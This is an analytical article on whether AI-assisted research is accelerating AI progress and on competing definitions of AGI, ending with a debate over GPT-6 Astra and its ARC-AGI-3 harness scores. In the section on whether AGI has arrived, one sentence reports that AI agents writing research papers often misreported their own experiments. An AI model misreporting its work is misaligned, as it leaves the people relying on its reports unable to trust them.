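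The economists trace a small improvement around the loop. If researchers make their algorithms 1% more efficient, a model of the same ability needs about 1% less computing power to train. The economists estimate from the past relationship between computing power and ECI scores that this would raise the next model's score by 0.065 points. A better model then adds to the company's research effort, by an amount that nobody has measured directly. The extra effort leads to further improvement, and the economists estimate that 1% more effort makes the algorithms about 1% more efficient, because effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.

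For the loop to sustain itself, the 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least another 1%, or about 15% per full point (1 / 0.065 ≈ 15). To estimate the actual figure, the economists compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave researchers no help at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, the gain Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). This is below 15%, so they conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

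The economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which makes their conclusion safer. But a few variations on their calculation show that other assumptions could overturn that conclusion.

| Assumption | Gain in effort per ECI point | Gain needed | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity, spread evenly over 16 points | 9% | 15% | No |
| Twofold productivity, spread evenly | 4% | 15% | No |
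| Fourfold productivity, all from the last 8 points | 19% | 15% | Yes |
| As in the first row, but algorithms improve tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | Yes |

The third row matters because the help that researchers get from AI has probably grown with each model, as Cunningham and colleagues also expect, so an average over 16 points may understate how strong the feedback is now. The fourth row uses a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, which they cite but don't use in their calculation. This estimate fits poorly with their other figures because, combined with training runs that grow four- to fivefold a year, it would imply that the best ECI score rises by about 25 points a year, far more than anyone has observed.

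A loop below 15% can still make a large difference. At 9% per point, an initial gain of 1% leads to another of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. Growth in staff and computing power would then produce over twice as much algorithmic progress in the long run as it would without AI's help, but progress would slow if that growth stopped.

The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help as much as more computing power. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that many past improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If that's generally true, agents could discover excellent algorithms that a company lacks the chips to use. Progress might also be confined to tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. AI could then get better at improving algorithms quickly while becoming more useful only slowly in work that is harder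 to check.

In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a different model that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In that model, progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and it can also start to amplify itself before anyone can see it speeding up. A steady trend today is therefore weak evidence about how fast progress will be next year.

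### How fast the models are improving

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The technology writer Ramez Naam reads the published data as evidence against an acceleration, and Epoch's scores give his view some support. The best score rose from 136.6 to 150 between September 2024 and August 2025, or about 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 by June 2026, or about 14.9 points a year. The rate hardly changed even though use of coding agents increased enormously during the second period.

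The scores aren't precise enough to rule out a moderate acceleration. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the model that set the June record, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the true rate since August 2025 could be from about 11 to 19 points a year. These figures also predate GPT-6 Astra, and agents helped less with models trained in early 2026 than with those now in development.

Whether progress is accelerating can also depend on the scale. If time horizons double at regular intervals, from one hour to two, then four, then eight, each step adds more hours but the doubling rate is constant. Epoch AI tests for acceleration using the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which turns steady doubling into a straight line, so only faster doubling counts as acceleration.

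AI progress clearly accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score became about 90% faster in April, and that growth in METR's time horizons became 40% faster in October. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning. Anthropic didn't release Claude Code, its coding agent, until February 2025. The largest recent acceleration therefore came from new training methods, at a time when agents did little of the research.

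OpenAI's internal version of the index shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 2.4 points, or about 17%, more than Epoch's. OpenAI warns that its models score higher on its own version than on Epoch's, so the difference may not be due to the company's agents. A constant advantage would not affect the growth rate, but an advantage that grew by 2.4 points a year would explain the whole difference.

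The two rates also cover different periods. Epoch's scores suggest a rate of about 14.9 points a year since August 2025, which would reduce the gap to 1.5 points.

Even if the full 2.4 points is a real gain, it could come from more computing power, without any help from agents. The economists estimate that a company would gain 2.4 points by increasing its effective computing power by about an extra 45% in a year, for example by growing it 6.5 times instead of 4.5 times. OpenAI's computing power has grown, and the company has also learned more about training methods and hired more people, so nobody can work out AI's contribution from the growth rate alone.

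The difference is also small compared with the changes that companies have said would concern them. If the normal rate is 14 points a year, double that would be 28 points. If agents doubled the rate of algorithmic progress but computing power grew as before, the index would rise by roughly 20 points a year, because in the economists' figures more than half of the improvement comes from computing power.

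Anthropic has twice looked for acceleration due to AI and found less than its threshold requires. In July 2026, it published a system card for Claude Opus 5, which is a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its research staff and did not meet its test for dramatic acceleration. In its later card for Claude Opus 5.5, it found no sustained doubling of the rate of progress due to AI. These findings are self-reported too, but they come from a company whose chief executive describes progress as drastically faster. Both could be true, since progress could be 1.5 times as fast as before, or could have doubled mainly because of computing power.

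To separate these causes, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. This would be expensive, so they also propose using agents in place of additional staff, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers said that more researchers would barely help without more computing power, even a very large increase in agents' work would probably do little to speed up the next model.

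## How AGI is defined, and what each definition asks you to measure

Even an exact figure for how much a company's agents had sped up its research wouldn't show whether the company had built AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "Recursive AI", which carries out the whole of AI R&D without human input, from AGI, which matches a well-educated adult across the range of mental abilities. Other researchers merge the two. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, uses the label AGI for the level at which a system keeps improving itself without help.

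Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted the main definitions by what they count as an achievement, then used them to judge the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are weak evidence about today's models. But the definitions clearly disagree because they measure different things.

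### Better than people at most paid work

OpenAI's best-known definition, from its 2018 Charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply it, an evaluator would have to list the work people are paid for, give samples of it to both AI and people, and calculate the share that AI did better.

Whether AI outperforms people at most work depends on how work is measured. Suppose desk jobs make up 40% of hours worked but 55% of pay, and AI outperforms people at every desk job and no other job. AI then outperforms people at most work measured by pay, but not by hours. Counting occupations could give a third figure.

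The Charter's definition also doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform or what tools they can use. Outperforming the average bookkeeper is much easier than outperforming the best one, and a bookkeeper with a spreadsheet is harder to beat than one without. "Highly autonomous" rules out a system that a person has to correct every hour, so OpenAI's research intern, which works under human direction, would probably not qualify even if it could do every other job equally well. But the definition doesn't set an error rate. If an AI drafts 95 contracts out of 100 better than a lawyer would and puts a ruinous clause in each of the other five, it outperforms the lawyer on most contracts but may do much worse financially.

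The economic value of work also changes over time. In 1800 most people worked on farms. Machines have since taken over much of that work, but farm machinery isn't considered AGI. When a machine does a job cheaply, people pay less for that job and move to others, so a tester has to decide whether to use a list of work from 2018, from today or from the day of the test.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also uses a looser definition, describing AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. A system could be smarter than most people in conversation and still be too unreliable to hold a job. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in April 2026 give AGI less prominence than the Charter did.

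An AI's income is a poor substitute for measuring its work. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone earns billions of dollars but isn't intelligent.

### Reward in every environment a computer can describe

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, left both work and people out of their definition. For them, intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they turned into a formula:

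Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(μ, π) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
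| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

An environment can be very simple. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for a correct guess. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually learns this and changes its guess.

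If there were only two environments, with descriptions of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other scores 0.8/8 + 0.4/32, or about 0.11. An agent that earns 0.4 and 1.0 scores about 0.08, although its unweighted average is higher. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Critics think the weights favor simplicity too much. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out that the simplest problems get a very high weight, and that complexity is not the same as difficulty.

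The formula captures part of what most people mean by "general". IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that only remembers which actions have worked before would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, however, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest, a tester would have to run every shorter one and see what it produces. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually finish. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this limit, known as the halting problem. The tester can therefore find shorter descriptions but can't, in general, prove that any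 of them is the shortest.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) adapts the original measure, which can't be used directly on real agents, into a version that can. Legg and Hutter had suggested in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, so that the search can end. Any such version still requires a choice of programming language. Switching languages changes each K by no more than a fixed amount, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable choices. But a difference of ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

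Even a perfect calculation would only rank agents. The formula doesn't refer to human performance, so it sets no threshold for AGI. A tester could run people through the same environments and use their score as the threshold, but would have to decide which people to test, as with the Charter.

### How efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that leaving people out of the definition was a mistake, because intelligence can currently be measured meaningfully only over human-relevant tasks. He also thinks that most tests wrongly measure skill, which intelligence produces but which a developer can also obtain in other ways. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the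 practice.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses Chollet's idea as a fraction, in which the speed at which a system acquires a skill is divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They would score the same on an ordinary test, but Chollet would rate the first far higher.

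Chollet gives a formula for how far the test differs from the practice, which he calls generalization difficulty:

GD = H(test solution | training solution) / H(test solution)

H is the length of the shortest program, the same quantity as Legg and Hutter's K. The vertical bar means "given". The test solution is the shortest program that performs well enough in the test, and the training solution is the shortest one that performs perfectly in training. If the test solution takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch but 300 given the training solution, the generalization difficulty is 0.3. If the training solution works unchanged in the test, the difficulty is zero and success is no evidence of an ability to adapt.

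Testers can only approximate this, because H has the same flaw as K. Chollet proposes building puzzles that assume only what people seem to be born knowing: that objects persist, that some things act with goals, and how small numbers and basic geometry work. The puzzles contain no words or even arrows, since people have to learn what an arrow means. He based his benchmark, ARC, on this principle.

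Chollet's definition requires comparing the system with people who have had no relevant training, and it rules out outside knowledge. The tester decides how reliable the system must be by setting a threshold of "sufficient skill" for each task, which Chollet acknowledges is subjective. The software around the model, called the harness, also affects the score. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

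This scheme is hard to apply to today's large models. They were trained on enormous amounts of text that outsiders can't fully inspect, so nobody outside the company can fill in the bottom half of the fraction. Chollet wrote that testers shouldn't use such a test on a system with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. A model's high score may reflect practice on similar puzzles, and outsiders can't count how many it practised on.

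Some people also doubt that learning efficiency is what matters. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it. Legg and Hutter discussed a similar puzzle, whether a young child who learns quickly but can do little is as intelligent as an adult. Learning efficiency matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how AI will handle a problem nobody has seen before, but it makes little difference to someone whose job is at risk whether the system that replaces them learned from a thousand examples or a trillion.

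Chollet describes general intelligence as a spectrum and does not set a threshold for AGI. In his view, even human intelligence is general only to a degree. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points but bad at finding the longest one.

### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid, Levels of AGI, based on the standard levels of driving automation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the grid's two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how an AI system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level.

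The rows of the grid are levels of performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the thresholds for the upper four:

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

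Emerging is the level below these. The grid has two columns, narrow and general, where "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes an adapted copy of the grid that lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso Narrow AI. According to Aguilera Briones, Competent AGI best matches what people used to mean by AGI.

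To place a system on the grid, a tester would choose the tasks, recruit skilled adults and see where the AI ranks among them. Skill matters because the median adult can't translate Finnish at all, so a program that knows a few phrases would beat them. Beating the median Finnish translator is much harder. High levels also require large samples. If a tester recruits 100 translators at random, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them is in the top 1%, in which case beating them all wouldn't establish the Virtuoso level.

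A system has to reach its level on "most" tasks, which is as ambiguous here as it is in the Charter. Suppose an AI reaches the 90th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and only the 20th on the other 40. It is Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent if "most" means three-quarters, because it reaches the median on only 60 tasks. Percentiles are also a poor measure of reliability. An AI translator could match the median professional in average quality while occasionally leaving out a "not", which few professionals would do.

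According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the other dimension, generality, because its two columns class every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality instead. These would help classify systems that handle all kinds of text but no images, which are clearly broader than AlphaGo and narrower than a person.

Papers disagree about how Morris and colleagues classified the models of their time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that systems from around 2024 reached "Emerging AGI", while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that they counted as "Competent" narrow AI and not as any level of AGI. The two descriptions may imply similar abilities, but a headline writer could use the first to announce that AGI had arrived.

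### Ten domains of human ability

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of mental abilities and the level of skill. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that is based on a century of test results and that most modern IQ tests follow. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that they took a standard list of 16 abilities, excluded the physical and some of the sensory ones, and drew their ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

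The published scores cover two models, which are now history: GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what the Congress of Vienna was for | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
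| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
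| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain score is a sum of smaller scores. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 scored 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 out of 1 for planning, and 0 out of 1 for adapting to an unstated rule, for a total of 7.

Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used the original scores. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5, so the 57% shouldn't be read as describing current AI.

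Hendrycks and colleagues set the human standard, a score of 100%, at a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and they explain that a college degree alone would not be enough. A system could therefore outscore the typical graduate and still fall short of that standard. A tester could measure the gap between the typical graduate and the standard by giving the same tasks to a few hundred graduates.

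Tool use is more contentious. A model can look up facts with a search engine, or reread a very long conversation to make up for having no lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the abilities a model lacks. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a task involves weeks of accumulated detail. People use notebooks too, so relying on stored text need not count against a model when the task is remembering a grocery list. That defense is weaker for something like a new employee's gradual sense of how an office runs, which is hard to write down.

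Assessors use the best tests available at the time to judge whether a system can do each task, so two careful assessors could reach different totals.

### What happens when the weights change

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the domains equal weight to favour breadth and acknowledged that other weights could be reasonable. The following table applies other rules to the same scores.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
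|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning get 20% each; the other six share the rest | 39% | 79% |
| The three memory domains get 20% each; the other seven share the rest | 24% | 44% |
| Number of domains with at least half the points | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Score in the weakest domain | 0% | 0% |

If AGI requires a score of 100%, no reasonable weights would make GPT-5 qualify, because it would pass only if nothing but reading, writing and mathematics counted. With a lower pass mark, the weights become decisive. At 75%, GPT-5 would have been AGI under the second rule and well short of it under the first. Someone who mainly wants help with documents might prefer the second rule, and someone who wants an assistant that learns on the job might prefer the third, so neither choice is obviously dishonest.

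Requiring a minimum score in every domain has an even larger effect. A model with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage would total 90%, but it would fail any rule that required even one point in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about such a case, comparing the gap to amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for a compromise between an average and a minimum. He used a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

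AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, weak domains lower the result more. It becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at −1. GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average (Fourati's figure is one point above the published total), 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. Averaged over all values of p from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

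The 16% depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth. If he had used one hundredth, GPT-5 would have scored about 39%. The strict averages are also very sensitive to the weakest domain. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% would raise its ordinary average by 3 points, but its geometric mean from 16% to 55%. Fourati argues that the combined 24% is realistic because it is close to GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of Chollet's benchmark, but percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

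*The Geometry of Benchmarks* uses a system's worst result within each family of abilities, rather than an average, and sets a threshold for every family at every level. Strength in mathematics therefore can't make up for weakness in memory. However, one badly designed test can block a system that should pass.

### Definitions that forecasters use

Forecasters need a definition that someone can check on a particular date, which usually means naming the tests in advance. Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, has two questions about AGI. In the one about "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation, and work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to with at least 90% accuracy. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explore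 all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The Metaculus question about the "first general AI system" has much harder criteria. Its Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges may send images and sound. The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions when it has a suitable robot body, solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and pass a large multiple-choice exam with at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. A system that averaged 95% but scored 70% in one subject would therefore fail. The model car task requires physical work, which the definitions by Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. leave out.

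These conditions are far more precise than "most economically valuable work", but their precision can make them hard to verify. For the SAT, Metaculus requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten past exams. This was a sensible guard against memorising the answers, but a developer that trains on much of the web could hardly prove that its model meets it. The question might stay unresolved even if a system were far better at mathematics than any student. A Metaculus forecast is about these particular tests, so it can't be compared directly with one that uses another definition.

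The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and successful forecasters, uses a broader standard. Its AGI must do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The percentile matches the Expert level in Google DeepMind's grid, but "every" is much more demanding than "most". Suppose there are 400 such occupations, and a tester has an exam for each one that wrongly fails 1% of the systems that deserve to pass. A system that deserved to pass all 400 exams would still fail about four.

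A fair test would let both sides use the profession's ordinary software, and would have to last for months in jobs where mistakes take that long to surface. It would also need a definition of "better" for jobs such as psychotherapy or diplomacy, where people may value dealing with a human.

AGI Society reports that Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a less strict test made up of ten very different tasks. They would treat success at any eight as strong evidence of generality, even if the two that a system failed were important.

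### Faults that recur

Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Effort is the easiest of these to overlook. An AI that gets $10,000 of computing time for a problem may beat a person who gets an hour, but lose to the same person if both have a budget of $100. Anyone who reports that AI has outperformed people should also report how much time and money each side used.

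Definitions of AGI differ in whom they compare AI with. The comparison can be with a well-educated adult, the median skilled adult or the top tenth of a profession. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* includes a definition in which AI must beat "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill. An AI that is better than 60% of accountants at accounting would meet the median standard but not the top-tenth or "smartest humans" standards.

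Even a carefully chosen group changes over time, because accountants now use AI too. If the people in the comparison are allowed to use the latest models, their performance rises with every release, and AI working alone may never outperform them. If they aren't, the AI is compared with a kind of accountant who is becoming rare. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement addresses this problem by fixing the comparison at 2024, but the Charter's definition of AGI doesn't specify a date.

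Averages can also hide gaps within a domain as well as between domains. GPT-5's 6 points for auditory processing came entirely from speech recognition and the quality of its voice. It scored zero for distinguishing speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement. A rule requiring at least half the points in every domain would still have passed GPT-5 on auditory processing, because a minimum only catches gaps at the level it applies to.

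A test becomes less informative once developers start aiming at it. Chollet writes that a system can do well on a known task without intelligence if its developers build in the required knowledge or train it on unlimited examples. Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the test, and advise evaluators to reword the questions or use different ones of the same kind. If a model scores 95% on the published questions and 70% on reworded ones, the 25-point gap may be due to familiarity with the published questions.

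Anyone can repeat a fixed, public test, but a developer can also prepare for it. New tasks graded by people are harder to prepare for, but the result depends on the graders. A secret test reduces both problems while it stays secret, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds it. A developer could prepare even for a workable version of the universal intelligence measure by training on the simplest environments, which count for most of the score.

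## Has AGI arrived? Three answers

After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the long disagreement over what AGI means focused on that model. Within a week, some people said that AGI had arrived, and others said that the evidence fell short. A third group thought the question had no useful answer. The three groups disagreed much less about Astra's test results than about what those results meant.

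### The case that it has arrived

Greg Brockman's statements were more cautious than the headlines about them. According to Information Age, he told reporters at the launch briefing that people might look back in a couple of years, ask when AGI was created, and decide that it was "about this model". He was just as vague about the date in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that "in some ways" we are "into the AGI era now" and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

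Brockman's interview remark is easier to check than the personal opinion he gave at the briefing, because it is a prediction about what other people will think. A survey could show whether most people believe that one of those three models qualifies as AGI. But Brockman could make that prediction without believing that Astra is AGI.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without qualification. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X on 6 September, congratulating OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he didn't define AGI. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas. Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and expects to supply many more chips. Nvidia's financial interest doesn't make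 Huang wrong, but his post added no evidence to what OpenAI and outside testers had already published.

It was also Huang's second such declaration of the year. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed an unusual test for AGI, whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang said that AGI had already been achieved (Fortune, 2026). TechSpot adds that he didn't think AI could run Nvidia, and that he called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call for the quarter before Astra's launch. His two declarations conflict unless he changed his definition in between, because the September one said AGI had arrived with a model that OpenAI had not released in March.

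The most carefully argued "yes" is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary published in *Nature* seven months before Astra. Its four authors work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist.

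Their argument starts from the assumption that humans have general intelligence, and from the way we recognise it in one another. Nobody makes a new colleague sit a definitive exam. We notice that she can hold a conversation, do difficult work and deal with practical problems, and each of these makes us more confident. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence that they apply to AI in the same way:

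- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In their view, frontier models had already met the first two levels in February. Almost no one who has ever lived would meet the superhuman level, so it would be odd to require it of a machine that only has to match human intelligence. The comparison with people also weakens the objection that AI has gaps, since a physicist who can't cook, sing or speak a second language still has general intelligence.

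Astra made this case stronger. Axios reports that Astra can build a 3D city in a game engine and design an animated car transmission in engineering software, and that it set new records on tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics. Brockman told Stratechery that some of the guides OpenAI had carefully written to show its models how to work inside the company made Astra perform worse, because it could find better methods by itself. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but it describes the kind of adaptability that people usually mean by "general".

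The mathematical results are more striking. According to AGI Society, which publishes a journal on the subject, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra also helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done, and noted on 10 September that the proof still needed independent scrutiny.

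Someone who defends this answer can therefore say that nobody would doubt the general intelligence of a person with Astra's record, so doubting Astra's is a double standard. The reply is that a person's exam results are informative partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who wins medals in mathematics can nearly always keep an accurate record of their own work too. The abilities of AI models are much less closely linked. In the tests of open scientific problems described earlier, agents wrote complete research papers but often misreported their own experiments. An impressive result in one area is therefore weaker evidence of ability in other areas for a model than for a person.

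### Two accurate scores on ARC-AGI-3

The strongest evidence that Astra can deal with something new comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the benchmarks based on Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying actions. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying every possible move gets a low score.

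*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes the human baseline. About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Excluding players who did not complete a level probably makes its baseline harder to beat.

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every model, Astra can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the history when it gets long.

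| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The press reported the best figure in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort settings. The gap between the columns is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points.

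In the standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A model that doesn't reason privately may put more of its thinking into its notes, which the standard harness keeps, but this is a guess.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. With its reasoning preserved and its history summarised, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI blamed the harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after each action, which meant Sol had to work out the game afresh every turn, and for deleting the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI argued that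 a test should use the settings its customers use.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores come from a standardised harness without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. By September it had decided to publish results from both harnesses.

Each score is accurate, but for a different combination of model and software. Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores because they were tested under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, so Astra did about eight times as well. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web admits that it did this too.

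Astra scored 99.9% with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. This setup is closer to what a customer gets and to the conditions under which people took the test, since a human player remembers what they were thinking one move ago. The adapter is therefore arguably the fairer way to compare Astra with people, although the standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other.

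The claim that Astra matches humans also comes from its results with the adapter. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Without the adapter, Astra scored 62.7%, which may still be better than the average person. OpenAI estimated in July that the average human tester would score 48%, since people can solve every game but many lose points by using more actions than the baseline. The comparison is loose because that estimate was for the public games and Astra's score was for a different set.

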